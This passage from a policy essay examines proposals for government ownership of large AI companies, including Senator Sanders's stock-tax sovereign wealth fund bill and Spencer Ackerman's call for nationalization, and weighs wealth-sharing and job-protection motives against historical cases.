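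Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies. His bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the stock's voting rights to block decisions it considered harmful. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

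The senator's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The fund would own half of the companies, so they would have to be worth $14 trillion together, and the estimate must include far more than OpenAI and Anthropic. The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. If the companies lost value, the fund would bear half the loss, and the dividends would probably shrink.

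The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few rich men. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

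That law is poorly suited to the purpose because it no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation anyway. Sanders's bill may avoid compensation by calling the transfer a tax, though the companies would challenge it.

Ackerman's comparison to a weapon relies on military salience, but much of his argument is about who can be trusted. He points out that researchers keep building a technology that some of them think could kill everyone. Sanders likewise wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The six variables do not include the danger of an accident. Among the thirteen cases, that danger was most prominent in recombinant DNA, where it led to laboratory safety rules but no change of ownership.

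### Motives the six variables miss

A large civilian market and a high price usually protect private owners from state takeover. For someone who wants to share the wealth from AI, however, both are reasons for the state to take a stake, since higher sales would provide more money to distribute and higher company values would make the public fund larger. A government that took shares through a tax would not have to pay for them. Sharing wealth was not the main purpose of any takeover or state-led project among the thirteen cases, so the comparison may underestimate the chance that the United States will acquire large stakes in AI companies.

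Sharing wealth does not require control, however. Nonvoting shares would pay the same dividends as voting ones, and Thierer suggests broad taxes as an alternative to ownership. Bessent's proposal is mainly meant to fund investment accounts, whereas Sanders wants voting rights as well as the money. If sharing wealth becomes a more popular motive, the government is more likely to become a shareholder than to run the companies.

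Protecting jobs gives officials a stronger reason to seek control. The Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute. At Airbus, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over how to divide job cuts between their countries. But these governments were protecting the companies' own workers. Most of the jobs AI threatens are at the companies that buy it, so an official who wanted to save them would have to limit what AI developers may sell or how employers may use it. A law could impose either limit without government ownership.
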